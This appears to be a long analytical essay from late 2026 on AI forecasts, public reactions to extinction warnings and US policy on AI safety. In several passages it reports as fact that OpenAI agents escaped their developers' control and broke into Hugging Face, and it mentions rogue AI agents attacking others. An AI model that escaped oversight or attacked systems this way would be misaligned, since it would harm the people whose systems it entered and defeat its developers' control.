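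In November 2026, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Epoch had given six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings, though two matched a contractor at analyzing a data centre.

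One explanation for the contrast is that a computer can check a proof, so a model can try again until it succeeds, while nothing comparable checks whether a research report has found the important point. Marcus had raised this possibility in October, after OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results. He wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that the system could be a real step toward AGI or a clever use of proof-checking software "with no generality whatsoever", and that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to tell. His prediction that AGI would not arrive in 2026 looks likely to hold, but his claim at the end of 2025 that the field had reached "diminishing returns" from scaling looks much less accurate.

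Sacks's record is mixed too. As he said, no single company has pulled far ahead of the others. But "still at zero" poorly describes the agents that escaped OpenAI's control and broke into Hugging Face.

### The forecasts of November 2026

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) began to move the *AI 2027* dates earlier again because programming agents were improving faster than the group had expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a small further change in August. METR published a study of Anthropic on 5 November.

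According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on an index of many tests, but since October 2025 they had been gaining about 29 a year, or 1.9 times the earlier pace. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Four-fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so by this estimate AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

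In August, the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down, meaning AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. They also calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario that Marcus had declared postponed. The table shows the dates by which two of them saw even odds of AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work.

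| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, with *AI 2027* | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | Team's range: 35–65% before 2028 | The same |

Marcus's victory therefore lasted about a year, but the table gives little reason to trust the latest dates either. Lifland pushed his median back by four years between April and November 2025, then moved it several years earlier in 2026. Forecasters are right to change their minds when the evidence changes, but changes this large also show how little the evidence constrains their forecasts.

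The METR study doesn't give the new dates enough support. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how hard it assumed the tests were. The 80% was openly a guess, and the public version of the report omits the evidence for a key claim, that faster growth in the computing used for training doesn't explain the change. Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed the findings, now points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic may also have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which METR did not rule out. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. Tadepalli calculates that even a factor of seven would mean the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. Answers from OpenAI's researchers to a more careful question implied a factor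 of about 1.3. Tadepalli also notes that a study of AI research can't show how quickly AI will master other fields.

Some safety advocates have doubts too. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that others are treating one possibility as the expected outcome.

### The missing wave of unemployment

Predictions of mass job loss have done worst so far, although the deadlines for the boldest haven't passed. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, or by 2030 at the latest.

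Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026), a post on an anonymous website, reports that American employers announced about 1.2 million job cuts in 2025 and mentioned AI in about 55,000 of them. It also cites a National Bureau of Economic Research survey in which 90% of senior executives said AI had not affected employment at their companies over the previous three years. Altman has admitted that some companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. In 2026, employers blamed AI for more than 100,000 cuts, which is close to double the 2025 number but still less than 0.1% of American workers.

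So Sacks has been right about jobs so far. But announced layoffs don't include people whom companies never hire, and a collapse in entry-level work would probably appear first as a drop in hiring. Lichtenberg's article on Sacks also cited July 2025, when layoffs jumped by 140% and employers linked nearly half of them to AI and other "technological updates".

### Crying wolf

People can score a forecast about test results or revenue because it has a deadline and a measurable outcome. They can't score Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade in the same way, or the 5% that the typical researcher gave AI Impacts. Someone who often gives a 10% chance of rain can be checked against a hundred such days, but a forecast of human extinction has only one outcome to check. A person who gives extinction a 10% chance should still expect a quiet year, so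 a quiet year doesn't refute the estimate. Nothing has confirmed it either. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can escape their developers' control, which falls far short of causing extinction.

Critics reply that safety advocates have raised too many false alarms. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and no disaster followed, and each new model since then has come with warnings but caused no catastrophe. Most warnings of extinction, however, are about systems that don't exist yet, so the lack of a disaster so far doesn't refute them.

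Suppose an advocate thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving in the next ten years, spread evenly at five percentage points a year, and that it would have a 20% chance of killing everyone. The risk over the decade is half of 20%, or 10%. If three years pass without superintelligence, the chance that it arrives in the remaining seven is 35 out of 85, or about 41%, and 20% of that is 8.2%. Three safe years should therefore lower the advocate's figure from 10% to about 8%. The 20% stays the same because nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so the whole drop comes from the delay.

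The cry-wolf argument works against a different claim. Suppose the advocate had said there was a 10% chance that models already in use were deadly, and that deadly models had an even chance of causing a catastrophe each year. If the models were deadly, the chance of three years without a catastrophe would be only one in eight, so three safe years should cut the 10% to about 1.4%. Anyone who made that claim in 2023 would deserve very little attention now.

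The same reasoning works against safety advocates if companies build superintelligence and several years pass without harm, since the 20% should then fall quickly. Advocates who name early dates also give people good reason to distrust the next one, even if the danger is real. Paul Christiano has now named one of the nearest dates. Mowshowitz reports that in November Christiano warned that AI could take over within six to twelve months. If Christiano meant a 10% chance, a 2027 without a takeover would hardly count against him, because he would have given that outcome a 90% chance.

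## How do the warnings and the labels affect the public?

Most people hear that AI could kill everyone, or that the person saying so is a doomer or a salesman, and decide whether to worry or act without ever checking the forecaster's record. Campaigners have tried to find out which warnings lead to action, and in November 2025 one group concluded that extinction was the worst subject for that purpose.

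### Eighteen messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for the messages most likely to make people sign a petition or contact a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling.

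Market researchers call this method maximum difference scaling. It prevents people from rating everything highly. It produced nearly 16,000 sets of choices, in which each message appeared about 3,500 times.

Of the six themes, jobs scored highest. Children came second, and all three messages about them did about equally well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

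Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers they have never experienced. These are established ideas in psychology, but the researchers concede that nobody in the project tested them on warnings about AI. They also cite Google data showing that searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement in 2023, but were very low even then. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news of the death of a 16-year-old Californian, Adam Raine, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them.

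The researchers have a stake in the result. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They consider themselves part of the AI safety community and want a public movement. They hope that anger about chatbots and suicide will lead to safety testing and independent audits, which would also guard against catastrophe. Andrew Ng objects to this way of choosing a message. But their stake makes the result more believable, because it went against the warning that had moved them.

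A more serious limit is that the method ranks messages against one another, so one theme must come last even if all six would persuade people to sign a petition. Picking a message in a survey is also much easier than acting on it. In the project's focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme might therefore lead fewer people to act than its score suggests.

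Other polling supports the idea that people can believe in the danger and still do nothing. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction, or 25% of all voters, left AI out of their top two.

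A later test suggests that warnings of catastrophe can persuade people if they come at the end of a longer story. In July and August 2026, a research firm played messages to separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who used dials to record their reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story worked with all four groups. It began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then described the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophes. Because focus groups are small, the result is a lead for campaigners to follow up but does not measure public opinion.

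### The warning that broke through

Jacob Coxon's thread of 8 September opened with the prospect of catastrophe. A day later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described "an online panic" and attributed it to a difference in how researchers and the public hear probabilities. Inside a laboratory, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something new. To other people, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

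Trippenbach and colleagues had speculated that much of the population might be "constitutionally incapable of engaging with" existential risk. That looks wrong after September. But Coxon was an insider who gave up stock options to speak, and OpenAI's agents had recently escaped, neither of which the researchers could include in their test. The escape would matter because, as the paper explains, people judge a danger partly by how easily they can think of an example. Axios adds that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres, so many of Coxon's readers had in effect already heard the first two parts of the story that worked in the dial tests.

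The best evidence that priorities changed is the jump in AI's ranking that Blue Rose Research measured after the thread. In its late January survey of 8,559 people, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues (Blue Rose Research, 2026). By 18 September it ranked 22nd, about level with crime (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*).

ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) had warned in March against trusting Blue Rose on AI, noting that on the last slide of an earlier report, Blue Rose looked for the rhetoric that most "increases support for Democrats". ITIF is a think tank that takes money from technology companies, so it has an interest too. Its objection is a good reason to be wary of how Blue Rose words its statements about AI, but a weaker reason to doubt the ranking, because a firm that wants Democrats to win needs to know what voters care about.

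### Seven in ten, or one in four?

Polls taken after the thread found that large majorities were worried about human survival. The most striking are a Politico poll, which The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covered on 16 September, and one in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They are hard to compare with earlier polls because the questions differ. The fairest baseline is a question that YouGov (2023) put to 1,989 adults in November 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares those answers with newer ones.

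| Poll | Date | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | November 2023 | They were concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 43% |
| Jain | May and June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| YouGov | By September 2026 | They were concerned about AI ending humanity | Liberals 61%, conservatives 44% |
| Politico | September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity" | 63% |
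| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | They were concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The figures of 27% in June and 73% in September aren't comparable measures of fear, because someone who thinks extinction unlikely can still be "somewhat concerned" that AI could potentially threaten survival. In Quinnipiac's poll, 35% of respondents gave that milder answer. Only YouGov's figures allow a rough comparison over time. In 2023, liberals (42%) and conservatives (45%) were about equally worried. Since then, concern has risen by 19 points among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives. Some of that rise may have come before Coxon's thread.

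Republicans and Democrats had also been close on broader questions. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found in June 2025 that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found that about 85% of each party perceived risk from AI in June 2026. In the second half of September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The split may be new, or the earlier questions may have missed it because they didn't separate the most worried people from everyone else. But in the Politico poll, 17% of Trump voters and the same share of Harris voters thought it "almost certain" that AI would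 destroy humanity.

The thread seems to have barely changed how people expect AI to affect their own lives. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. That rise came before the public had heard of Coxon. In late September the figure was 53%. The small drop doesn't suggest that talk of extinction made people forget present harms, which is consistent with the Zurich experiments.

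### A month later

People were still worried after the news about Coxon had faded. On 8 October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. They mostly wanted to slow AI down, not end it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) had found the same in September. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety.

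AI did not become a leading issue at the midterm elections. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) collected the figures at the end of October in *Was this the AI election?*. Fewer than 0.5% of voters told the New York Times and Siena that AI or data centres mattered most to their vote, against 22% for the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% called AI the most important problem facing the country. These figures show that AI's rise had begun from a very low position, but not whether it slipped back after September, because these pollsters asked for a single issue whereas Blue Rose ranked 39. AI still came ahead of crime, guns and racism in the Times/Siena poll of battleground states, and one campaign in Montana ran an advertisement in which Paul Christiano warned of extinction.

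The message test's findings hold up better for action than for attention. An extinction warning can get the attention of tens of millions of people, and many of them will tell pollsters they are afraid, but few had made the issue the main reason for their vote eight weeks later.

### Distrusted and believed

People heard Coxon's warning alongside a lot of abuse of the people giving it. Critics called the warning a marketing stunt, an "op" and a hoax. Yet Hashim and colleagues report that 60% of voters, and 65% of swing voters, thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". In the Quinnipiac poll, however, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot.

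In 1966 Elaine Walster and colleagues had people read a convicted criminal's views on the courts. He persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for leniency, but he was persuasive when he argued for tougher courts, which would have been bad for him. Listeners may reason the same way about an executive who says his own product is dangerous. The accusation that fear is a sales pitch could do so much damage because it implies that the warning serves the executive after all.

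Naming a speaker's funder can change what people believe even when the evidence is good. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The odds that a doctor would prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had paid for the trial as when the government had, whether the trial was rigorous or weak. If people respond the same way to news that a billionaire funds a safety group, they will discount its good arguments as well as its bad ones.

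But the effect may not last. Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss reported in 1951 that students were over three times as likely to change their minds when an article was attributed to a trustworthy source, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, as when the same article was attributed to an untrustworthy one, such as the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, and the students remembered the claim better than its source.

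Insulting labels may sway fewer people than the people who use them hope. The psychologist Michael Wood found in 2016 that calling an allegation a "conspiracy theory" did not make people believe it any less. "Doomer" also dismisses a claim without answering it, but it describes a person rather than a claim, and Wood's experiments were not about AI. His results are a reason to doubt that the word has turned many people against the warnings, but they don't prove that it hasn't.

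A party's endorsement can matter more than a label. In experiments that Geoffrey Cohen published in 2003, liberal students supported a harsh welfare policy if they heard that Democrats backed it, and conservative students supported a generous one if they heard that Republicans did. The students denied that the party's position had influenced them. Opinion on AI shows a similar pattern. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, with Donald Trump in office and promoting AI, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans.

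Many Republicans support Trump but not his handling of AI. *Trump and AI* (2026) polled 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, just as he was calling the alarm a hoax. Among Republicans, 77% approved of him as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 73% put safety ahead of innovation. The Rutgers survey also found that majorities in both parties favored strict regulation. Partisan loyalty seems to have changed how people feel about AI more than what they want the government to do about it.

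### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Some critics accuse safety advocates of contributing to violence. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, but nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas, and prosecutors said he was carrying a document that predicted human extinction from AI and advocated killing the heads of AI companies. His public defender said he had been in a mental health crisis.

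Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers", according to Genetic Literacy Project's *AI doomsday projections*. If the prosecutors are right about the document, he has a point that safety advocates can't dismiss, because fear of extinction was part of the suspect's own explanation of his actions. Someone who believes that a few named executives may soon kill everyone can convince himself that violence is self-defense.

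But the belief did not come only from people whom Lehane would call doomers. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so if predicting catastrophe is incitement, he is guilty of it too. It is fairer to blame those who call for violence or portray particular people as murderers than to blame everyone who says that a technology is dangerous.

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of advanced AI, condemned the attack. It said the suspect had posted in its public online chat but had no role in the organization. Safety advocates also have a practical reason to oppose violence, since an attack on one executive would leave every laboratory running and discredit the people who want a treaty. This reasoning may not dissuade someone in a crisis, but it distinguishes the advocates' approach from the suspect's.

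Promoters of AI may also contribute to the danger. In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026), researchers who study extremism say that talk of AI as both inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. Someone who hears that AI will take their job, and that no vote or protest can prevent it, may conclude that lawful methods are useless. By this reasoning, the worst message is that AI might kill people and nobody can stop it. Company leaders come close to this when they warn of catastrophe and then say they must keep building because their rivals will. Advocates who argue that a treaty could work at least give people something peaceful to do.

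Such attacks also arise from grievances other than fear of extinction. A few days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots at the house of an Indianapolis city councilor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "No data centers".

A handful of cases can show what attackers believed, but not whether they would have stayed peaceful if they had heard fewer warnings. Belief alone predicts violence very poorly. If 27% of registered voters think extinction is likely, that is more than 45 million people, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. Yet a warning that is harmless to nearly everyone can still add to the number of attacks. If, purely for illustration, it drove one in ten million of those believers to violence, there would be four or five attackers. Coxon's thread brought the warning to a far larger audience, so comparing the number of attacks before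 and after September would be a rough test. But attacks are so rare that a rise from one to two could easily be chance.

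## How have the labels shaped policy?

Officials have used the quarrel's labels since at least 2024. A label influenced a decision if the decision would probably have gone differently without it. Nobody can test this directly, but dates can rule out some cases, because a word that a politician picks up after making a choice can't have caused it.

### "Hypothetical" risks in California

The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored California's SB 1047, written by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. The center had published the 2023 statement on extinction, and some opponents attacked the bill as a product of fear of extinction. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, blamed it on "delusional" think tanks. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, complained that it addressed "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation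 and discrimination. In September 2024, while the bill awaited his signature, Governor Gavin Newsom told a Salesforce conference that he was weighing demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones.

The word "hypothetical", a politer label than "doomer", had reached the governor, but it probably didn't decide his veto. In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to SB 1047's focus on the largest models. A year later he signed SB 53, which also deals with catastrophic risk and singles out the largest models. If the word "hypothetical" had put him off, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. The bills differed more in the burden they placed on companies. SB 53 mostly requires documents from them, while SB 1047, which most of the industry had fought, would have exposed them to lawsuits. The word may still have helped Democrats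 such as Lofgren oppose a safety bill without seeming to side with the companies.

### Paris and the safety institutes

JD Vance's speech in Paris in February 2025 is the best-known official attack on talk of AI safety. Vance mocked "hand-wringing" and suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush their future competitors, according to Casey Newton's Platformer column *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. But Vance was defending a choice Donald Trump had already made. Joe Biden's executive order had told AI companies to test powerful models and share the results with the government before release, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office, three weeks before the speech. The Republican Party had promised the repeal the previous summer in its platform, which blamed the order on "Radical Leftwing Ideas" and didn't mention doomers.

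Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Critics suspected the government of trying to please Washington, and the timing fits. The institute stopped working on bias but kept working on the dangers Vance had dismissed. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, which suggests the government still took the risk of losing control of AI seriously.

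In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", he said. The institute had never had the power to limit anyone, since companies gave it their models voluntarily, and it continued to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks under its new name.

Vocabulary had mattered more in March, when Wired reported that the government had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to the institute's outside research partners and asked them to reduce "ideological bias" instead. Scientists who wanted to keep working with the institute had to describe their research differently, and some may have had to change it. The new wording probably hurt research on fairness at least as much as research on catastrophe.

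### The action plan of July 2025

The administration presented its AI Action Plan on 23 July at a Washington event that the *All-In* podcast co-hosted. In *Trump’s AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, Goldman (2025) called the day a victory lap for the accelerationists. She wrote that they had almost entirely displaced the people who worked on AI ethics and safety under Biden.

That is a fair account of who had influence, since David Sacks, Sriram Krishnan and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, were leading the policy. But the plan itself was less one-sided. It told the government's standards agency to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk, and it discouraged federal funding for states with burdensome AI rules. It also recommended research into understanding and controlling AI systems, and it gave Lutnick's renamed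 center the job of evaluating advanced models for national-security risks. Many safety advocates had been asking for that. Hostility to "doomers" seems to have done more to exclude the people given that label from policymaking than to keep their concerns out of the plan, as long as the plan called those concerns "security".

Goldman doubted that either group would win back its influence through philosophical arguments. She thought it more likely that something would go wrong and the public would push back.

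### The reversal of May 2026

Officials changed their minds within a year, before any disaster had occurred. In April 2026 they were still pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon state bills on AI safety and transparency. That month Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking ability led the company to restrict access. Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) describes days of round-the-clock alarm among senior officials, though the article relies on others' reporting.

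By early May, the New York Times was reporting that the administration might create a working group of officials and technology executives to consider formal government review of new models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI then said they would give the government early access to their models, which Lutnick's center was to review. Platformer wrote that Trump was reviving a Biden-era idea that his own officials had mocked. He issued a fuller order of his own on AI oversight in June, more than 16 months after revoking Biden's.

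Newton has a personal tie to Anthropic, but the main facts came from the Times and the companies. Sacks's recent departure as AI czar may have made the change easier, as may anger about data centres, which was putting Trump at odds with his own voters. Mythos is still the best explanation, because officials could see for themselves what it did. The National Security Agency was using it to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products, and the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120.

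A year of jokes about doomers did not stop officials from asking for tests, but it may have affected how they explained the requests. They spoke of hackers and national security rather than extinction, so they could ask for tests without admitting that safety advocates had been right about any larger danger.

The change did not make them friendlier to Anthropic either. The Pentagon had tried to designate the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow "all lawful use" of its models. As a result, some officials were phasing out Anthropic's technology over six months while others were helping agencies get more of it.

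### "Hoax Buster"

Trump had said little about extinction before Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September and Dario Amodei called for pacing AI development on 12 September. In Ireland on 13 September, Trump blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces". He also acknowledged that AI needed some regulation but gave no specifics, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

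The next day he dropped the concession. In posts on Truth Social, his social network, he wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax and called himself the "Hoax Buster". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) notes that he was answering Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who had all asked for more government oversight. Altman had written that weekend that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness".

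That same Monday, President Trump called Jensen Huang of Nvidia during Huang's live interview at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. Huang put the call on speaker, and Trump told thousands of executives and investors that "the robots will not be taking over".

The posts contradict themselves in one respect. Trump boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, but there was nothing to stop if the danger is a hoax. If the government did have to step in, then AI needed a guardrail other than an intelligent president.

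Trump had opposed regulation from the start, so his policy did not come from the word "hoax". He had other reasons for it, above all the race with China and a stock market that had risen with spending on AI. Share prices slipped that Monday morning because investors thought a slowdown might reduce demand for chips and construction. But calling the fear of AI a hoax changed what the argument was about. As Zachary Basu of Axios reports, Trump put that fear in the same category as the Russia investigation and his impeachments, which his supporters already regarded as attacks on him. Sacks and his co-hosts had already suggested that the alarm was a "psyop" tied to the election. After 14 September, a Republican who asked for limits on AI was also contradicting Trump's claim that the fear was a hoax.

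### Officials who kept working on guardrails

The administration was already divided when Coxon resigned. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) had described the split six days earlier, on 2 September. According to an Atlantic report summarized in Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were open to regulation, while Lutnick wanted the federal government not to interfere. Bessent had said that America couldn't pause, so he evidently thought the government could regulate AI without stopping it.

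Three days after the president's "hoax" posts dismissed the danger as imaginary, Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported that senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails.

Later in the year Wiles, the most powerful member of the group in favor of rules, left her post. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes her as the "then" chief of staff who had coordinated AI policy for eight months. Her exit probably affected the daily work more than the word "hoax" did, because someone has to get a dozen agencies to agree.

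### Republicans who didn't say "hoax"

The label did not work on Congress as intended, since many Republicans neither repeated it nor went quiet. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). The day after the posts, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their bill. In a letter first published in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), they argued that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts". The letter referred to recent attacks and did not rely on forecasts of extinction.

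*Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) found a very wide range of proposals in mid-September. The table lists the main ones, including a bill that Hawley announced at a hearing on 30 September.

| Sponsors | What they proposed |
|---|---|
| Hawley (Republican) and Blumenthal (Democrat) | A federal program to assess and monitor AI systems |
| John Thune (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | A duty for companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them |
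| Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | The Frontier Act, a comprehensive law on AI |
| Nathaniel Moran (Republican) and Ted Lieu (Democrat) | A "kill switch" in AI systems that a person can activate |
| Bernie Sanders (independent) and Greg Casar (Democrat) | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development, with up to 20 years in prison for violators |
| Ruben Gallego (Democrat) | A bipartisan Senate committee on AI with the power to issue subpoenas |
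| Hawley | Legal liability for companies whose AI agents attack others |

Thune leads the Senate Republicans, so the interest extended beyond the party's rebels. Even so, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party.

None of these proposals could become law before the November elections, mainly because too little time remained on the legislative calendar. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for legislation as essentially shut by 16 September. Late that month, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs as the only one with a plausible chance.

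Johnson said he would recall the House "if we had the solution" and warned Congress against rules it didn't yet understand, but he didn't call the danger a hoax. Like Sacks, he argued that companies worried about their speed could slow themselves down. Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but disagreed on what to do, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and then the president's signature. Congress could easily have got stuck even if nobody had used the word "doomer".

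The label's influence would be easier to see if Republicans had abandoned a bill with enough votes to pass in order to avoid contradicting Trump. No AI safety bill had that much support before the election.

### An accord on "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September, Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the big AI companies met, as Johnson had wanted. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the steps are voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would appoint about ten people to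 oversee it.

This was two weeks after he had called the danger a hoax, and external audits make sense only if the danger is real. He still opposed binding rules but had quietly dropped the claim that there was nothing to control. The accord even allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks treated it as the solution. It is much closer to what Sacks and Johnson had asked for than to what Amodei had, since it involves no government inspections.

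The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI" and asked Congress to write the term into law. Safety advocates need the word "superintelligence" to explain that their main fear is not about today's chatbots. Read literally under the president's usage, the Sanders and Casar ban on superintelligence would cover a spam filter. This could easily confuse voters, though it needn't confuse a court, because bills define their own terms.

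### The midterms

Some candidates thought the warnings would appeal to voters. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's essay had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. He said so before Trump's "hoax" posts, so he wasn't defying them, but he evidently didn't expect the position to lose him votes in a swing state. Barack Obama was privately urging Democrats to make AI a top priority.

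Hashim and colleagues argued that Trump's stance was bad politics as well as bad policy and would hurt him later. The midterms were a poor test of that claim because fewer than one voter in 200 names AI as the most important issue. The result in a state like Michigan therefore can't show what voters there thought of Amodei's warning or Trump's answer to it. It is more revealing that so many politicians in both parties chose to sound worried while the president was telling them not to be.

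### The federal testing center

The accord made the government's testers more important, because outsiders would otherwise have to take the companies' word. The center that Lutnick renamed in 2025 now has its third name in less than three years, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News and dated 8 November, found the center in poor shape. It gets $10 million a year. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the center's parent agency has been filling in. The center has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI, whose models the center tests, had asked policymakers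 to give the center more money and support.

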